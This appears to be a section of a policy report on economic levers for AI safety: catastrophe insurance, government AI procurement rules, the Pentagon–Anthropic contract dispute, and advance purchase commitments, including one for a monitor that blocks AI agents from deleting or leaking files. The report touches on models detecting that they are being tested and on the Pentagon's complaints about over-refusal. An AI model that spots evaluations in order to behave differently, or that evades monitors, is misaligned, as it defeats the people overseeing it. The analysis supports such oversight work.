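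He doesn't expect this market to appear without a legal requirement to insure, and he thinks a badly designed one would achieve very little.

| | The requirement Trout opposes | The requirement he favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many providers and deployers | A few providers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, with exclusions for disasters | Named disasters, with no exclusions for them |
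| Cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including a provider's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and no such subsidiaries |

The broad version of AI risk insurance would mostly rearrange existing coverage. Insurers would sell small policies and learn about the risk as claims came in, while the largest providers would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

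The narrow version has the opposite problem, since insurers may not want to sell such a policy. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of that amount a year, but he expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. If $2 billion were available at the same rates, it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or at most 0.3% of Anthropic's sales at their 2026 pace, so finding an insurer is a harder problem than paying the premium.

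Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Nuclear plant operators have one. If five providers owned a mutual equally and one of them caused a $2 billion loss, each would in effect pay $400 million, so all five would have a reason to inspect each other. They could also pay for safety research together, since they would all share the savings. If the providers refused to form a mutual, the government could force insurers to set up a joint pool. Trout expects a pool to cost more and prevent less harm than a mutual would.

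Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that any insurer could tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one. Trout concedes much of this but replies that even a crude premium based on a provider's size would discourage the provider from deploying AI too fast. That is a reasonable defence of compulsory insurance, but such a premium wouldn't increase demand for safety features, because a provider could lower it by running fewer agents but not by making them safer.

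A mutual could hold safety back. Under a negligence rule, a provider that meets the industry's usual standard of care will often owe nothing, so a single insurer for the whole industry would save money by keeping that standard low. Trout recognises this danger and recommends strict liability, under which the insurer's payouts would fall only if accidents became fewer or smaller. His plan therefore needs a change in liability law as well as a requirement to insure. He completed the research before he joined AIUC, which did not pay for it. AIUC could gain from wider use of AI insurance, though perhaps not from a monopoly insurer owned by the AI companies.

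No policy can pay out after a disaster that leaves nobody to claim. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make such a disaster less likely. Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on the same effect. Both proposals are open to the objection that companies may prevent only the smaller harms.

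## Government purchasing rules and purchase commitments

Insurers can reward safety only if they can measure it, but a large buyer can require safety features in a contract, as the US government did when it ordered 5,000 Fords with airbags. Governments also have more reason than a travel agency to care about harm to third parties, since many of the people affected are voters.

### Standards, points and promises

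A minimum standard excludes every bid that falls short of it. Suppose an agency has to take the cheapest bid. One company offers an AI agent for $1 million, and another offers a similar agent in a sandbox for $1.06 million. The first company wins because it left out the sandbox. If the agency requires a sandbox, both companies have to supply one and both can charge for it. But neither gains anything by doing more than the standard requires.

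An agency can give companies a reason to go further by awarding extra points for safer bids. Suppose it awards up to 20 points for safety and up to 80 for price, with

price points = 80 × (lowest bid ÷ this bid)

The $1 million bid gets 80 points for price and 8 for safety, a total of 88. The $1.06 million bid gets 75.5 for price and 18 for safety, and wins with 93.5. It would win at any price below about $1.14 million, so the formula commits the agency to paying up to $143,000 more for ten extra safety points. The less safe company could still win, by 88 points to 85.9, if it cut its price to $900,000. If the agency considers some risks unacceptable at any price, it also needs a minimum safety standard.

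Neither method helps much if nobody sells the product yet. In that case a buyer can make an advance market commitment, a binding promise to pay a set price for any product that meets a published specification. If nobody develops one, the buyer pays nothing. A commitment fixes the price before the company invests, whereas the provider in Tsoy's model had to do its safety training before bargaining over fees.

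### Rules that start next year

Officials can be as present-biased as anyone else. In the first section's example, a present-biased company refused to pay $60,000 for a safety feature today but would commit to buying it a year later. An official with the same bias would sign a rule that takes effect next year. When next year comes, the official would rather skip the feature, but the rule requires buying it. The delay also helps with annual budgets, because nobody has spent next year's money yet.

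The US budget office's main rules on buying AI also applied only after a delay. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) covered new contracts only if the agency invited bids at least 180 days after the memo came out.

But present bias also affects the officials who enforce the rule. Suppose an official can spend two days testing a vendor's safeguards or five minutes filing the vendor's signed statement that they work. If the rule accepts either, the official will usually file the statement. Vendors learn that a good statement is enough, and the standard no longer ensures that safeguards work. A rule is more likely to stay effective if it requires a test result and if testing is the tester's only job.

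### What US and European buyers ask for

The 2025 memo does require agencies to test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, and their contracts must let them keep testing it, for example every three or six months. For independent evaluations, agencies must use their own test data, which "should not be accessible to the vendor" and should resemble the data in real use. This makes it harder for a vendor to train its model for the test, and perhaps harder for the model to detect that it is being tested. The memo also encourages agencies to pay vendors partly by performance, and to require vendors to go back to the previous version of a model if a new one falls short.

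A second memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), covers the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models. Vought tells agencies to get four things from each vendor: its acceptable use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks and test results; user guides; and a way for users to report bad answers, which can be "a general inbox". Agencies may use vendors' disclosures to score bids if they say so in advance, so they can give extra points for safety but don't have to.

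The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, added its own terms in October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the final clause, which calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and open about uncertainty. The government may run automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may stop using the model at any time. If it ends a contract because the vendor broke the terms, the vendor owes at most 25% of the order's value towards the cost of removing the system.

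| Requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|
| The system works in tests before and after the purchase (April 2025 memo) | The agency, or the vendor under close supervision |
| The vendor supplies documents and a way to complain (December 2025 memo) | The agency reads them |
| The vendor makes reasonable efforts on accuracy (GSA) | The government may run tests |
| The vendor reports weaker safety guardrails within seven days (GSA) | The vendor |
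| The vendor reports serious breaches of the clause within 72 hours (GSA) | The vendor |

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, contractors use subcontractors' statements and records of their own checks to show that they comply with the clause. The government also has the right to run tests, which are a much stronger check, but an agency with no testers may never use that right.

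The rules mostly require things an agency would notice and want anyway, such as accurate answers and protection for its data. They require much less for the benefit of outsiders. The duty to report weaker guardrails comes closest to protecting them, but it sets no minimum strength for the guardrails. Both memos also exempt national security systems, which have their own policies and could do some of the worst damage.

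European public bodies buying AI can use model contract clauses developed from terms written by the city of Amsterdam. A network of procurement experts supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, and a lighter version covers other systems. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, make human oversight possible, cooperate with the buyer's audits, and meet agreed levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

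The clauses are voluntary, but a city can use them now, before the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. They go further on oversight and audits than the American rules do. However, the buyer has to fill in details such as the required accuracy, and a town with no AI specialist may well accept whatever figure the supplier suggests.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A large buyer can also use its power to get fewer restrictions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

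Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises what happened next from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

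The Pentagon's main argument is about over-refusal, when a model refuses a request it should have accepted. In an office this wastes a few minutes, but in battle it could get people killed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Katsas also wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

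The disagreement about weapons is partly about reliability, which the Pentagon could test and has its own reason to want, since an unreliable weapon would also harm its troops. Better tests would not settle the disagreement about surveillance. A restriction on surveillance protects people outside the contract and only makes the product less useful to the Pentagon. There is a good argument that Congress and the courts, rather than a software supplier, should decide which surveillance to allow. But if "any lawful use" becomes the standard term, the supplier's restrictions will no longer protect people when the law is weak or out of date.

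The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down a second designation that Hegseth had made under a different law. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

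On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

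The contract mattered little to Anthropic, because the full $200 million would have been about 1.2% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Although it has an interest in giving a high figure, even a fraction of that would exceed the value of the contract. A smaller provider might drop its restrictions to avoid the same treatment.

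GSA briefly sought something similar from every AI vendor. The first draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), said that an AI system "must not refuse" government requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". It would also have let the government use the system for any lawful government purpose. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA dropped both terms in June. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June draft limited the government's use to the work described in each contract. Vendors had objected to the first draft, so sellers have some power to protect their restrictions when they act together.

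### Defence suppliers that graded themselves

The Pentagon is a much stricter buyer when its own information is at risk. Since the end of 2017, suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements, such as encryption and a second login step. For years, most suppliers vouched for their own compliance. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general checked a small sample of suppliers and found that they had not applied the requirements consistently.

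A supplier's self-assessment can be far from the truth. In January 2021 the supplier MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but it didn't correct the score until June 2023, after prosecutors had sent a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

The Pentagon's answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Suppliers with only basic contract information still assess themselves every year, but most with more sensitive information will need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor. A certificate lasts three years, and a senior official must confirm each year that the company still complies. The Pentagon began putting CMMC into new contracts in November 2025 and scheduled the outside assessments to become a general condition a year later.

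The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment and the yearly confirmations would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, or $35,000 a year. A supplier that makes a 10% profit on Pentagon work would need $350,000 of such work a year to cover this. Some small suppliers will probably stop doing Pentagon work, and others will raise their prices. The estimate excludes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, on the grounds that suppliers already had to meet them.

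It is too early to know whether certified suppliers suffer fewer breaches. Outside assessors should catch a company that claims a security score of 104 when its true score is −142, but a company can pass its assessment and become careless a month later. Assessors may also be lenient, because suppliers choose and pay them. The Pentagon could learn more by comparing breaches at suppliers that got certificates early with breaches at similar suppliers that got them late.

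Agencies that buy AI may soon have outside evidence without setting up a programme like CMMC. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of frontier AI to have independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A buyer anywhere could ask bidders for their audit reports, then reject bidders with serious unresolved problems or give extra points to those with few. This would especially help a town or small company that can't test a model itself.

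How much buyers learn will depend on what the auditors examine. If a company's safety policy is weak, buyers learn little from an audit that finds the company followed it. An audit of the developer also can't show whether a deployer has given its agents too much access, so buyers would still have to check their own use of the model.

### A guaranteed price for a vaccine

Standards and audits improve products that companies already sell. The best-known attempt to pay for a product in advance was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. It was killing hundreds of thousands of small children a year, mostly in countries too poor to attract vaccine makers. In 2007, Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for the vaccines, and the commitment took effect in 2009.

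A company had to offer its vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, which poor countries and Gavi, an international vaccine fund, would pay. Donors added another $3.50 a dose at first, bringing the price to $7. They divided their $1.5 billion according to how much of the target of 200 million doses a year each company promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, and so qualified for $225 million each. That covered the extra $3.50 on about 64 million doses, roughly the first fifth of the 300 million each company would supply. The average price over the ten years would be $4.25 a dose.

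The donors also required a vaccine to protect against the strains behind at least 60% of serious cases in the region where it would be used, including three named strains. An independent committee decided whether a vaccine qualified. The donors did not promise to buy any particular quantity, so a company earned the subsidy only if countries asked for its vaccine.

In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that three vaccines had qualified and that more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Not all of those lives can be attributed to the commitment, because Gavi would probably have bought some pneumococcal vaccine without it. Pneumococcal vaccine spread faster than rotavirus vaccine, which reached poor countries at about the same time without such a commitment. This suggests that the commitment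 helped, but other differences between the two vaccines could also explain the faster spread.

Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, argued that the donors overpaid. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished developing the new ones when the commitment began. Most of the subsidy went to these two companies, so it led to little new research. Kremer and his colleagues accept that the vaccines were close to completion but put more weight on factory capacity. A company that has finished its research still has to decide how many doses to make for people who can pay little, and even with the subsidy, supply was short in the early years. The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, arrived about a decade after the commitment began and cost $2 a dose. This supports the critics' view that $3.50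 was more than necessary in the long run, although a low price is easier to offer after others have shown that the market exists.

### What a commitment for AI safety would have to specify

Suppose several governments wanted a monitor that stops AI agents from deleting or leaking files. Deployers would pay $2,000 for a yearly subscription, and the governments could promise the developer another $10,000 for each of the first 20,000 subscriptions, a commitment of $200 million. The developer would have to keep offering the monitor at $2,000 afterwards. A low permanent price is more realistic for software than for vaccines, because another copy costs very little to supply.

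The specification would need to limit false alarms as well as set a minimum success rate, because a monitor that blocks everything is safe but useless. The governments might require a monitor to stop at least 95% of harmful actions and block no more than one in 1,000 harmless ones. If it stopped all 59 harmful actions in a test, they could be 95% confident that it met the first requirement. For the same confidence about the second, they would need to test about 3,000 harmless actions without a false alarm. But a monitor that stops 99% of harmful actions has only about a 55% chance of stopping 59 in a row, so a fair test would be much larger and allow a few misses.

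Independent evaluators would have to run the test, since the governments would save money by failing a good monitor and the developer would gain by passing a bad one. The evaluators would have to keep the test cases secret and replace them often. They would also have to retest the monitor on new AI models, perhaps every year, with part of the payment depending on the result. Unlike a vaccine, which can work against the same bacteria for many years, a monitor built for this year's agents may miss what next year's agents do.

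The $2,000 from each deployer would show that somebody wants the product, as countries' requests did for the vaccine. This works for a feature that prevents lost files, because the deployer bears much of the harm. But most deployers would pay nothing for a classifier that stops strangers from making weapons, so the governments would have to pay the whole price and rely entirely on their test to judge whether it was any good.

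A purchase commitment would be a poor way to pay for research whose result nobody can yet describe. If governments offered $1 billion for "an aligned model", they would have no agreed test of whether a company had delivered one, so companies could reasonably expect a dispute over payment. Grants suit such research better because they fund the work whether or not it succeeds. The vaccine commitment worked with products that were nearly finished. The closest AI equivalents to those products are probably monitors, sandboxes and testing tools that already exist in early versions.

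Developers would also have to believe that the governments would still pay several years later. The vaccine donors signed binding agreements, and the World Bank took responsibility for paying on time. An AI company would want a similar guarantee, such as money already in a separate account. A developer deciding whether to spend five years on a safeguard would remember that the Pentagon demanded new terms from Anthropic seven months after signing a contract.
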